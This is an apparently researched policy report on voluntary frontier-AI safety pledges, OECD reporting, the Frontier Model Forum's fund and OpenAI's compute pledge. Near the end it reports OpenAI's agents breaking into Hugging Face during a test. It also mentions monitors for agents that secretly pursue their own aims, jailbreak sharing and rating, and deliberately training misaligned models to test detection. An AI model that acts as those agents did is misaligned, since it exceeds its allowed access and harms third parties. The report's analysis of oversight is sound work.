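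PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* goes through the alleged violations clause by clause. It begins with clause I, which commits companies to assess a model's risks before deployment and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". PauseAI alleges only that Google violated the spirit of this clause. The evidence supports little more than that, since Google said it had tested the model internally before release, and the clause doesn't say when a company must publish the results.

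The charge under clause VIII is stronger. Companies promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models. Google did not say in its published reports whether any government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and PauseAI records that in April the company did not answer Fortune's direct questions about the UK institute. Google gave the explanation to a magazine in August, five months after the release. The clause has no deadline, so Google can argue that it eventually complied, but an explanation in August was of little use to anyone deciding in March whether to trust the model.

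The UK institute's late access looks worse than either charge, but the Seoul text didn't clearly forbid it. Clause I mentions evaluations by a company's home government, defined as the government of the country where the company is headquartered, and by other bodies that government considers appropriate. Google is headquartered in the United States. A promise of testing before deployment came from the Bletchley summit, not Seoul.

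Most of the letter's demands would fill gaps in the commitments' wording. The parliamentarians wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name every outside tester and give the test dates. The Seoul text does not define deployment, so meeting the first demand would have settled the argument about the "experimental" label.

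OpenAI and xAI drew criticism as well as Google. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after launch, and by late August xAI had published none for Grok 4, which it had released in July. OpenAI declined to write a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's own reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. When frontier AI is defined by comparison with the most advanced models, any company that sells several models at once can argue that its weaker ones don't qualify. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said his group had concentrated on Google because its AI laboratory, DeepMind, is based in London.

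PauseAI did not accuse Google of breaking the research clause, but one of the signatories, Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, asked how much of Google's huge investment in AI went into public safety and how much into computing power. Google could have answered this question about clause V with a figure, but the pledge did not require one by any date. Computer Weekly reported that when the companies signed, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed their promises but said more formal regulation would need to back them up. Miller drew the same conclusion from the Gemini affair.

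### The New Delhi pledges

By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the series' focus had shifted from the existential risks discussed at Bletchley to the real-world impact of AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) notes that safety was not a core theme. On 19 February, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced two voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Indian developers including Sarvam AI signed them.

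The first promise is to analyse how people use the companies' AI systems and publish the results in anonymised, aggregated form. Fortune (2026) reports that the aim is to help policymakers and researchers understand AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The second promise is to test models better across languages and local settings. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives its title as "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations".

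Both promises involve research, and the one on usage data is easier to check than anything in clause V because it ends in a publication. Outsiders can't collect these records themselves, so even a modest release could support a lot of independent work. However, the companies choose what to aggregate, and they have an obvious interest in publishing the more flattering numbers. A table showing that many people use a chatbot for programming is little evidence of whether programmers are losing their jobs.

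This is close to the research on societal risks in the Seoul preamble, but its output is more clearly defined and its stated subject, economic change, is narrower. A company could publish excellent data on jobs every quarter without studying discrimination or privacy.

The promise on languages is more relevant to clause V. A safeguard that stops a dangerous request in English may fail when someone makes the same request in a language the developer never tested, and finding such failures improves a company's ability to judge its safeguards. DGA Group describes the promise as extending safety testing to more languages, but a company could instead measure how well its model translates Tamil or answers questions about Indian law. That would improve the product for many people without testing its safeguards in those languages.

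## Public reporting on research under the G7 code and China's industry pledge

The Seoul signatories promised transparency, but each company decides what to publish and how, so readers can seldom compare their accounts. The G7 governments wanted more uniform reporting under their own code of conduct, and companies that follow it can now publish answers to a common questionnaire. Chinese companies also promised more transparency in December 2024, through an industry alliance that belongs to a government think tank.

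The G7's Hiroshima Process code of October 2023 lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The eighth is to prioritise research that reduces societal, safety and security risks, along with investment in ways to mitigate them. Adobe lost a point in the scoring of the White House pledge because the scorers decided that fairness research was not safety research. Research on either subject counts under the G7 wording, but this breadth lets a company satisfy the action with whichever subject it finds cheapest.

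Companies don't sign the G7 code as they did the Seoul pledge, so the closest thing to a list of signatories is the list of organisations that have reported on how they apply it.

### The OECD questionnaire

In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises on economic and social policy, to find a way to monitor who was applying the code. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the result was a set of structured questions based on the eleven actions. The OECD opened it to companies on 7 February 2025. Brookings, an American think tank, counts 39 questions in seven sections.

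The sixth section of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* is about research and investment. In the 2025 version, it has four questions:

- (a) How does the organisation advance research and investment in the security, safety, fairness, interpretability and robustness of advanced AI, among other subjects?
- (b) How does it support research on content authentication, meaning ways to establish where an image, recording or text came from?
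- (c) Does it take part in joint projects or investments that advance AI safety, or tools for evaluating and reducing risk?
- (d) What research or investment is it pursuing to minimise socio-economic and environmental risks from AI?

All four questions mention investment, but none asks for figures on money, staff or compute. The first question covers so many subjects that a company could stop all its interpretability research and still answer it by describing its work on fairness.

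According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that an organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The organisation itself attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.

The OECD can privately request supporting evidence. It can also remove an organisation from its public list of participants for giving inaccurate information, acting inconsistently with its report, or going more than a year without submitting a new one. An overdue report is easy to detect, but someone outside the OECD would probably have to discover the other two problems, because its own staff don't look for them. Removal is a mild penalty, since the OECD states that it neither endorses the listed organisations nor certifies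 that they comply with the code.

### Who reports, and how often

The first 19 organisations published their reports in April 2025, as the OECD announced in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. There were 25 reports by the end of that year, and the OECD lists another 35 from 2026, the latest dated 19 November. At least 15 of the 25 organisations from the first year reported again. Amazon and SoftBank are among those that did not.

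The pilot's rules required a new report at least every twelve months. When the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026, it only "invited" organisations to update their reports annually. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all have first reports dated 15 April 2025 and second reports dated 2 October 2026, a gap of almost eighteen months. The companies may not be responsible for the whole gap, because the OECD published 31 reports on that October day, including some for the second quarter of the year.

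By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete a report under the new version, but only about 20 of them had one on the list by 19 November. Mistral AI, which has also not yet published the safety framework it promised under the Seoul pledge, is among those without a report. Meta and xAI did not pledge to report, and neither has a report from either year.

Version 2.0 has brought in smaller companies and companies that use AI rather than build it, as intended. The newcomers in 2026 include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Jus Mundi, a French legal-research company. Their answers may be useful to similar organisations, but they add little to what is known about research on frontier models. Cohere is the only 2026 newcomer that also signed at Seoul.

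### Three answers to one question

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all answered question (a) in April 2025, and their answers differ greatly in how much an outsider could check.

Google reported that it had published more than 300 papers on responsible AI, which anyone can look for in two public archives. It also named a grant fund that it had set up with other developers, and the other founders and the researchers who received grants could confirm that the fund exists. The paper count is less informative than it looks because Google gave no start date and said elsewhere in the same report only that "many" of the papers were relevant to managing risk. The count is also a running total, so it would remain true even if Google stopped publishing papers. Google (2025) had already used the same figure in February, in its own progress report on responsible AI.

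OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) links to particular pieces of work, including two on interpreting the inside of language models and one on fairness in ChatGPT. Readers can judge the quality of this work, which they couldn't do from a total of 300 papers alone. The rest of the answer is much vaguer. OpenAI wrote that it invests "heavily" in internal research and supports outsiders through grants, fellowships and partnerships, but it named no recipients and gave no amounts. It also didn't mention its 2023 pledge of a fifth of its compute for alignment, although the question was about investment.

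Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives no facts about research in its answer, only a sentence directing readers to five sections of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. The hub may well contain more than the other two answers combined, but Anthropic can edit it at any time. Its *Voluntary Commitments* page now refers to California's Senate Bill 53, which the state enacted five months after the report came out, so the text has changed since Anthropic pointed to it in April 2025.

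OpenAI's answer to question (c), on joint safety research, passed the OECD's completeness check because the box was not empty, even though the answer did not address the question. OpenAI wrote only "See response to question 5b", and 5b is about watermarks and other ways of labelling AI-generated content. This was probably a mistake, because OpenAI had relevant material elsewhere in the report, such as its 2024 agreements with the American and British government institutes on safety research and testing.

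An accurate general statement can also conceal a lapse. In its report, dated 18 April 2025, Google said it "regularly" published technical reports and model cards containing the results of its safety evaluations. But it had published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro only two days earlier, about three weeks after releasing the model, and did not publish the fuller account of its safety tests until ten days after the report. If the OECD had asked how many days passed between each model's release and the publication of its safety results, Google would have had to disclose the delay or give a false answer.

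### Comparing one year with the next

This kind of reporting creates a dated public record, so if a company describes a research programme in 2025 and leaves it out in 2026, critics can ask why. OpenAI, for example, wrote in its first report that its new chief economist had set up workstreams on the economic effects of AI, and that much of its research with outside academics was still preliminary. Anyone can now ask what those workstreams have published. Writing the report may also help the company. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications records that participants found the exercise internally beneficial, though this too is the companies' own account.

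So far the reports are hard to compare. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, reported that the OECD's analysis of the first 20 submissions found wide variance, partly because the form had little structure. Version 2.0 of the form is more structured and directs model developers, application developers and companies that only deploy AI to the questions most relevant to each. This should make answers from the same year easier to compare, but it may make a company's 2026 answers harder to compare with its 2025 ones, at least until a second round under the new version. The OECD is preparing another analysis, covering the reports it received by 1 September 2026.

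Microsoft has argued that nobody can properly assess progress while each organisation measures it differently, according to IT Brief Australia. Microsoft was also part of the informal, OECD-led task force that developed version 2.0, so it helped write questions that it also answers. That is a conflict of interest, but a questionnaire written without any developers might ask for figures that no company keeps.

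Adding a few numerical fields for safety staff, compute and papers would improve the research section more than further guidance on how to write the answers. The OECD's staff already check that every question has an answer, so they could make sure companies fill in these fields without judging the science, and a missing number is much easier to spot than an evasive paragraph. Companies define safety research differently, but a company that kept the same definition each year would still show whether its effort was growing or shrinking.

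Even honest figures would not show that the research was useful. Google wrote that its work on how people misuse generative AI contributes to the way it evaluates its own models. If so, the tests in its model cards should have changed after the papers appeared, and a reader could look for the connection. Someone would have to do this for each line of research, and the OECD has not taken on that work.

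### China's AI Safety Commitments

No Chinese company appears on the OECD's list, and Zhipu was the only one to sign the original Seoul pledge. The Carnegie Endowment says the others' absence from Seoul did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest, and reports that the pledge's creators had approached Chinese companies beforehand.

In December 2024, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) announced a separate pledge, the AI Safety Commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports 17 signatories and says the organiser, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, is part of CAICT. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among the signatories.

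According to AGORA's summary, the companies pledge to set up safety and risk management teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent, and do safety research. The summary includes no minimum amount of research and no date for reporting on it, though a second editor has not yet validated the summary. If the full text also lacks these details, its research clause has the same weakness as those in the White House and Seoul commitments.

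The Carnegie Endowment saw "distinctive similarities" between the Chinese pledge and the Seoul commitments, and hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit in February 2025. 01.AI and MiniMax did, but neither had published a safety framework by the end of that year. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that Chinese institutions also used the summit to launch the China AI Safety & Development Association. AI Frontiers wrote that the association might become important, but that China's other efforts against catastrophic risks from frontier AI had barely begun.

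CAICT is a very different overseer from the OECD. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes it as a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, with a central role in national AI standards, safety evaluations and company pledges. Signatories in China therefore make their promises to a body that helps write the standards they may later have to meet. That probably gives them a stronger reason to take their promises seriously than being listed on the OECD's website would. CAICT also tests models itself, and in a 58-page report on AI safety that November, it published the full results of its security evaluations of coding models for the first time.

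Such tests provide evidence that doesn't depend on a company's description of itself, and a model's safety matters more to most users than the size of its developer's research department. But the tests are a poor check on a promise to do research, because a company can pass by copying someone else's safeguard or fail after years of serious work on a hard problem. CAICT also has a stake in the success of the pledge, which it organised.

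Outsiders have some independent evidence about individual signatories. Alibaba Cloud received an F for existential safety in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, but that grade covers much more than research. CAICT could find out more by asking all the signatories the OECD's four research questions and publishing their answers. It could do this without an agreement with the G7, and readers could then compare Baidu's answers with Google's.

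## The Frontier Model Forum and its fund for outside researchers

The pledges described so far mostly leave each company to do its own research. But some questions are the same for every developer, such as how to measure whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Companies that study these questions together save effort and get answers they can compare. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to study such questions together, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a congressional subcommittee, lists the same six members.

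According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, the association identifies good safety practices, advances the science of AI safety and security, and helps companies, governments and researchers share information. It concentrates on severe dangers to the public, especially advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination and loss of privacy, which were research priorities in the White House pledge, fall outside that focus.

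Members' fees pay for the Forum, and a board of their representatives oversees it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, four of whom work in policy or public affairs. In the Forum's *Our purpose*, the founders promised an advisory board whose members would have a range of backgrounds, but neither the mission page nor the annual report mentions one.

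The Forum's revenue was $3 million in its 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before, which would not pay for much laboratory work. It mostly brings together experts from the member companies and elsewhere, and publishes what they agree on. Its biology group, for example, has produced a classification of safety tests and a three-tier scheme for deciding which test results to publish, which to share only with trusted experts and which to keep private. The Forum's newer *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a way to rate jailbreaks, which are repeatable ways of getting round a model's safeguards, by what they unlock and how easy they are to find and use. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

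The Forum can't claim much credit for its members' high scores on the White House pledge, because it admits only companies that already have a track record of safety.

### The money and its managers

The Forum's most direct support for research is the AI Safety Fund, which it announced on 25 October 2023. In the announcement, reproduced in AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2024), the Forum argued that industry's rapid progress called for new academic research on safety. The four founding companies contributed, along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The fund began with more than $10 million, and the annual report now describes it as a $12 million initiative. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* does not list Amazon or Meta, which joined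 the Forum later, as supporters.

At first an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund through its affiliate Meridian Prime. The institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) promised an advisory board for the fund and a call for proposals "within the next few months". The first open call came almost thirteen months later, on 18 November 2024.

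In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. Applicants for the second round had already submitted their proposals under rules which stated that the fund was "independent of its funders". When the Forum awarded the grants that November, its board included an employee of each corporate funder. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes the review as rigorous but doesn't name the reviewers. Meridian may have chosen the winners before it closed, in which case the change had little effect on this round and matters more for future grants.

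### How the fund chose projects

The fund invited researchers to take part in the first round and held open calls for the second.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Start | April 2024 | Calls in November and December 2024 |
| Selection | By invitation | From more than 100 proposals |
| Grants | 12 | 11 |
| Total | $4 million | Over $5.2 million |
| Average grant | About $333,000 | About $473,000 |
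| Manager when the grants were awarded | Meridian | The Forum |

In its open calls, the fund listed subjects it wanted researchers to study. The biosecurity call, the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), listed six, including whether a model could help someone get round the controls on dangerous viruses, and how developers might remove hazardous knowledge from a model so that nobody can restore it. Researchers could also propose other biosecurity subjects. Another call covered cybersecurity, and a third, the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (December 2024), covered AI agents and ways to authenticate synthetic media.

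Universities, non-profits, independent researchers and companies with a social mission could apply. Projects could last up to a year and cost up to $600,000, or $500,000 under the December call. The fund assessed proposals on eight criteria, including likely impact, feasibility, a plan for peer review and a procedure for handling dangerous findings. It preferred open publication but accepted limits on access if the applicant could justify them.

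Four of the eleven grants went to universities: the California Institute of Technology, Morgan State University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of Toronto. The other seven went to non-profits and companies, although the fund's founders had stressed the need for academic research. Morgan State is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, is building monitors to catch agents that secretly pursue their own aims. None of the eleven project titles refers to synthetic media, although it was one of the topics in the December call and the annual report lists it among the round's subjects.

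The two rounds total about $9.2 million, but Meserole wrote in his letter in the annual report that the Forum "allocated more than $10m", and he repeated the figure to Congress in 2026. Running costs or money set aside for later projects might explain the difference. At most $2.8 million of the $12 million would then be left, which the Forum plans to spend on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

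### The Virology Capabilities Test

In April 2024 the Frontier Model Forum announced that the fund's first grants would go to invited researchers working on ways to evaluate frontier models, with no open call. It would pay only for research on models that developers had already deployed, so a grant could help an outside researcher find a danger in a product on sale but would not support testing a model before its release. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, received one of the early grants.

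SecureBio used the money to build the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with original photographs and microscope images. It measures whether a model can give useful advice when an experiment goes wrong. Such advice could matter more to an attacker than textbook knowledge, which is easy to find without AI. Experts checked the questions, and SecureBio had finished the test by June 2025, when the Forum reported on it in *Latest from the FMF*.

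In April 2024 the Forum promised to publish research outcomes on the fund's website, but it now offers the virology dataset only to developers' safety teams, regulators and academics who work on AI and biology. This restriction is sensible, since a model could train on published questions and the material might help an attacker. A second early project, a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons from the company Nemesys Insights, had not yet been reviewed for hazards when the annual report came out.

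SecureBio and Nemesys received grants again in the second round. Repeat funding lets a capable team build on its work, but it also gives the team a reason to stay on good terms with the funder.

### What members tell each other

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement on sharing information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It has three categories:

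- vulnerabilities, such as a new jailbreak or a way to corrupt training data;
- threats, meaning attempts by outsiders to gain access to models or manipulate them;
- capabilities of concern, such as signs that a model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack, or act on its own in dangerous ways.

The third category is the closest to risk research. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model can warn rivals whose models may soon have it too, so they can test for it before release. The agreement permits these warnings but doesn't require them.

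The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The exchange is confidential, with legal arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. The Forum doesn't say how many reports members have exchanged or describe any case in which a warning changed a model. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether one member supplies most of the information while another only receives it.

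Members have used the shared material to write guidance and build test datasets for questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses. The Forum also plans to try sharing with non-member frontier developers. This would help because a jailbreak that works on several companies' models is just as useful to an attacker whether or not the companies are members.

Members also share information for commercial reasons. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies use the Forum to detect unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of someone else's. Meserole told Congress that a distilled model can acquire the original model's abilities without its safeguards, which is a safety problem. Distillation also produces cheaper competitors, and it costs American AI companies billions of dollars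 a year in profit, according to one estimate from US officials.

### Is pooled funding a good way to pay for research?

A common fund lets several companies split the cost of a test and all use it, which makes their results easier to compare. It also pays for work on frontier models that academics couldn't otherwise afford. Researchers funded from a pool depend less on any one company than those with a grant from Google or OpenAI alone.

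Critics can fairly object that the fund is tiny. It has totalled $12 million since 2023, including the philanthropists' share. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported spending $49.3 billion on research and development in 2024, or $12 million every two hours or so. Alphabet's figure includes work unrelated to AI, but excluding that work would hardly change the conclusion. Government programmes are also larger. The UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the institute's own grant scheme at £27 million.

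Defenders of the fund could reply that safety tests cost little compared with training a frontier model, so a modest grant can still produce something every developer needs. The Virology Capabilities Test supports that view. But at least 89 proposals went without a grant in the second round, and some of them probably deserved one. The companies also did not promise to refill the fund, so the money will run out even though their pledges to do risk research have no end date.

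Control over the choice of research subjects is a harder problem. The fund's calls concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and the behaviour of AI agents. These are serious dangers, but a researcher who wanted to study discrimination by chatbots, or whether the funders follow their own safety policies, would have struggled to fit any of the calls. To protect against interference, the fund had a conflict-of-interest policy and stated in its calls that criticism of the funders would not disqualify an applicant. The virology test can also produce results that embarrass the companies that paid for it. These protections help researchers publish unwelcome findings, but they don't widen the range of subjects the fund supports. Giving an outside body control of the subjects as well as the grants would do more, but the Forum reduced outside control when it took over from Meridian.

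Another objection concerns competition law. Rivals who meet to agree on safeguards could also agree to delay products or hinder smaller companies, and the confidentiality that protects dangerous information would hide such agreements too. The Forum answers that its exchange is narrow, voluntary and subject to legal checks. Cybersecurity companies have long shared data about attacks in a similar way. This is a good defence of sharing jailbreaks, but a weaker defence of sharing data on distillation, which serves both safety and the companies' interest in limiting competition.

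Uncertainty about the law can also discourage companies from sharing useful warnings. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the public could obtain information that they volunteer to the government. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) also called for clearer protections. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that three of the Forum's members want to launch a separate standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. If they do, the guidance will matter even more, because a common standard could determine which competitors can afford to stay in the market, whereas sharing a jailbreak mainly helps companies fix their models.

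## OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023, the month it helped found the Forum, OpenAI also promised to put a fifth of its computing power into alignment research, led by a new team called Superalignment. Ten months later OpenAI dissolved the team, and people familiar with its work said it had never received close to a fifth. OpenAI says it is keeping the promise. The pledge is worded loosely enough that both accounts could be accurate.

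### The wording of July 2023

Developers train models to behave well partly by having people rate their answers. OpenAI expected this method to fail for systems much smarter than people, because people could no longer supervise them reliably. Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead the search for something better and solve the core problem within four years. OpenAI planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and then to run it on vast amounts of compute. The plan had three parts:

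1. find a way to train models on tasks that people struggle to judge, for instance by having AI systems help to evaluate other AI systems;
2. check the resulting model by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings;
3. test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether these methods catch them.

OpenAI said in a footnote that a solution would have to convince the machine learning and safety community. Few research pledges give outsiders a role in judging success. But OpenAI also warned that it might not succeed, so the computing power was the firmest part of its promise.

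In the first paragraph of the announcement, OpenAI introduces the team and dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, it assigns the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" over four years and expects many teams to contribute. Strictly, OpenAI promised the compute to the problem rather than to the team, although it called the team its "chief basic research bet". It also described the team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT and on harms such as bias and disinformation, so a project to make ChatGPT less biased would not have counted towards the pledge.

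Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post reported the pledge as a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", without the words "to date". The omission greatly affects the amount, because "to date" limits the pledge to compute OpenAI had already secured.

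### How a fifth becomes 2 percent

Suppose a company can do 100 units of computing in the first year and its capacity triples every year. These figures are invented and may be quite different from OpenAI's. Over four years the company does 4,000 units of computing. The table shows how much goes to research under three readings of "20 percent".

| Units of computing (invented) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four years | Share of total |
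|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 | 100% |
| Research gets a fifth of each year's capacity | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |
| Research gets a fifth of the original capacity every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| Research gets 20 units in all, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |

As in Gan's scenario, the share shrinks because the allocation stays fixed while the company grows, and OpenAI planned to keep growing. If capacity multiplies by *g* each year, a fifth of the original capacity makes up 20/*g*^(*t*−1) percent of the total in year *t*. If capacity triples each year, the share falls from 20 percent to 6.7, 2.2 and then 0.7 percent. Even if capacity only doubles each year, the reserved computing power is 5.3 percent of the four-year total.

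"Secured" is also ambiguous. It could include machines that OpenAI had contracted for but not yet received, so the total that the fifth was based on may have been larger than what OpenAI was running that July. The announcement doesn't include a figure for that total.

The pledge leaves the timing just as open. A company that owed 20 units in all could hand over the whole amount in the last week of the four years, because 20 units is less than three days of computing at the fourth year's capacity. OpenAI's four years run until July 2027, so on this reading it could still keep the promise even if it had given the Superalignment team no compute.

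A better clause might read: "In every quarter, at least 20 percent of all the computing we do will go to research on aligning systems much smarter than people, and we will publish both totals." The total used to calculate the 20 percent would then grow with the company, and the company couldn't leave all the research until the end. The clause would also have to specify whether that total includes the computing that answers customers' questions. If half of a company's compute serves customers, a fifth of the remainder is only a tenth of the whole.

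A company could reasonably prefer to pledge a fixed amount of compute. In the invented example, a true fifth grows from 20 units to 540 over three years, and a small team might have no good use for 27 times as much compute. The company could then waste chips on poor experiments to meet its quota. But it could avoid this by pledging a lower percentage or lending the surplus to outside researchers, so the risk of waste doesn't justify announcing a fifth when the eventual share could be a fraction of one percent.

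### What the team received

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team who said that OpenAI never set aside the promised compute. The team, which had about 25 members at the end, received a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, reassessed every quarter. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets.

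One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The sources agreed, however, that the team never had anything close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, itself a much smaller amount than a fifth of its growing capacity.

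In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a system smarter than themselves. But one source said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and then had to take him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, the boardroom fight doesn't fully explain it, and OpenAI may have made the pledge without a plan for meeting it.

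All of these people spoke anonymously, which normally weakens a report, but they had good reason to. Some feared for their jobs or shares, and under OpenAI's exit agreements, former staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said the company had never enforced this term and would change it. Leike supported the main claim under his own name, writing after he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

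The New Yorker later reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team received only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. In the invented example, 2 percent over four years would fully satisfy one reading of the promise. But the team existed only for the first ten months, when a reserved fifth of the original compute should still have been a large share of the total. Even if the example's 20 units were spread evenly over the four years, the team would have received 5 percent of the compute in the first year. So 1 to 2 percent fits the promise only if OpenAI planned to provide most of the compute near the end, and no source described such a plan as more than a possible interpretation.

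### OpenAI's answer to the Senate

On 22 July 2024, five senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI planned to honour its promise to give 20 percent of "its computing resources" to "research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). If so, they asked OpenAI to describe the steps it was taking. They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered the senators with a yes. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), he wrote that the company would continue to uphold its promise to devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety-related research over multiple years. He added that OpenAI had always intended the compute for safety efforts across the company rather than for one team. He didn't say how much it had used so far, though the senators had not clearly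 asked for a figure.

Kwon was right that the 2023 announcement involved more than one team. But OpenAI had dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence, and "safety efforts" is a far larger category. It could include testing the next version of ChatGPT for harmful answers, which OpenAI would have had to do anyway. The senators had made this change easier for Kwon, since their question had already replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety and dropped the words "secured to date". Kwon's letter kept a reference to compute that OpenAI "had secured", but Altman left it out when he restated the promise the next day in a post that NDTV reproduced. Within thirteen months, OpenAI had broadened its promise from one research problem to safety in general, while presenting the broader promise as what it had originally meant.

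It's quite possible that OpenAI has used a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023 on safety in this wider sense. Showing this would require two figures, the total secured by then and the amount used for safety since.

### Reorganisations and new promises

OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024 and moved its researchers into its broader research efforts, as Goldman (2024) reported on the day Leike explained his resignation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, considered the case for having safety researchers work alongside the main research staff instead of in a separate group, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that safety would get enough priority. Researchers who work with the people building the next model may well influence it more, but they are much harder to count, and a manager who needs them for a product deadline can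 reassign them without closing a team.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would rely more on testing the models it was building than on theories about much later ones. That strategy is defensible, but it moved OpenAI away from the problem it had promised the compute for.

Less than ten days after dissolving the team, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards, Fortune (2024) reported. Altman sat on the committee until he left it in September (Morris, 2024). The committee could examine how OpenAI managed risk, but it was not a replacement for a research team. By late August, at least eight more researchers had left, including co-founder John Schulman, according to a later Fortune article (2024).

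OpenAI also disbanded its AGI readiness team in 2024. According to NeuronFeed, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the team, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the company had been "very research-focused" when she joined and had become more like a product company. Her description of the company's culture is relevant to the pledge but does not measure its research.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was expanding the monitoring of its most capable models, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, during a test in July. The monitoring software checks a model's reasoning and internal state for signs of trouble. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that this uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it covers, meaning the compute used to run the models. This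 figure is separate from the 20 percent OpenAI pledged. OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total computing it monitors. If it monitored a tenth, the monitoring would use compute equal to 2 percent of the total.

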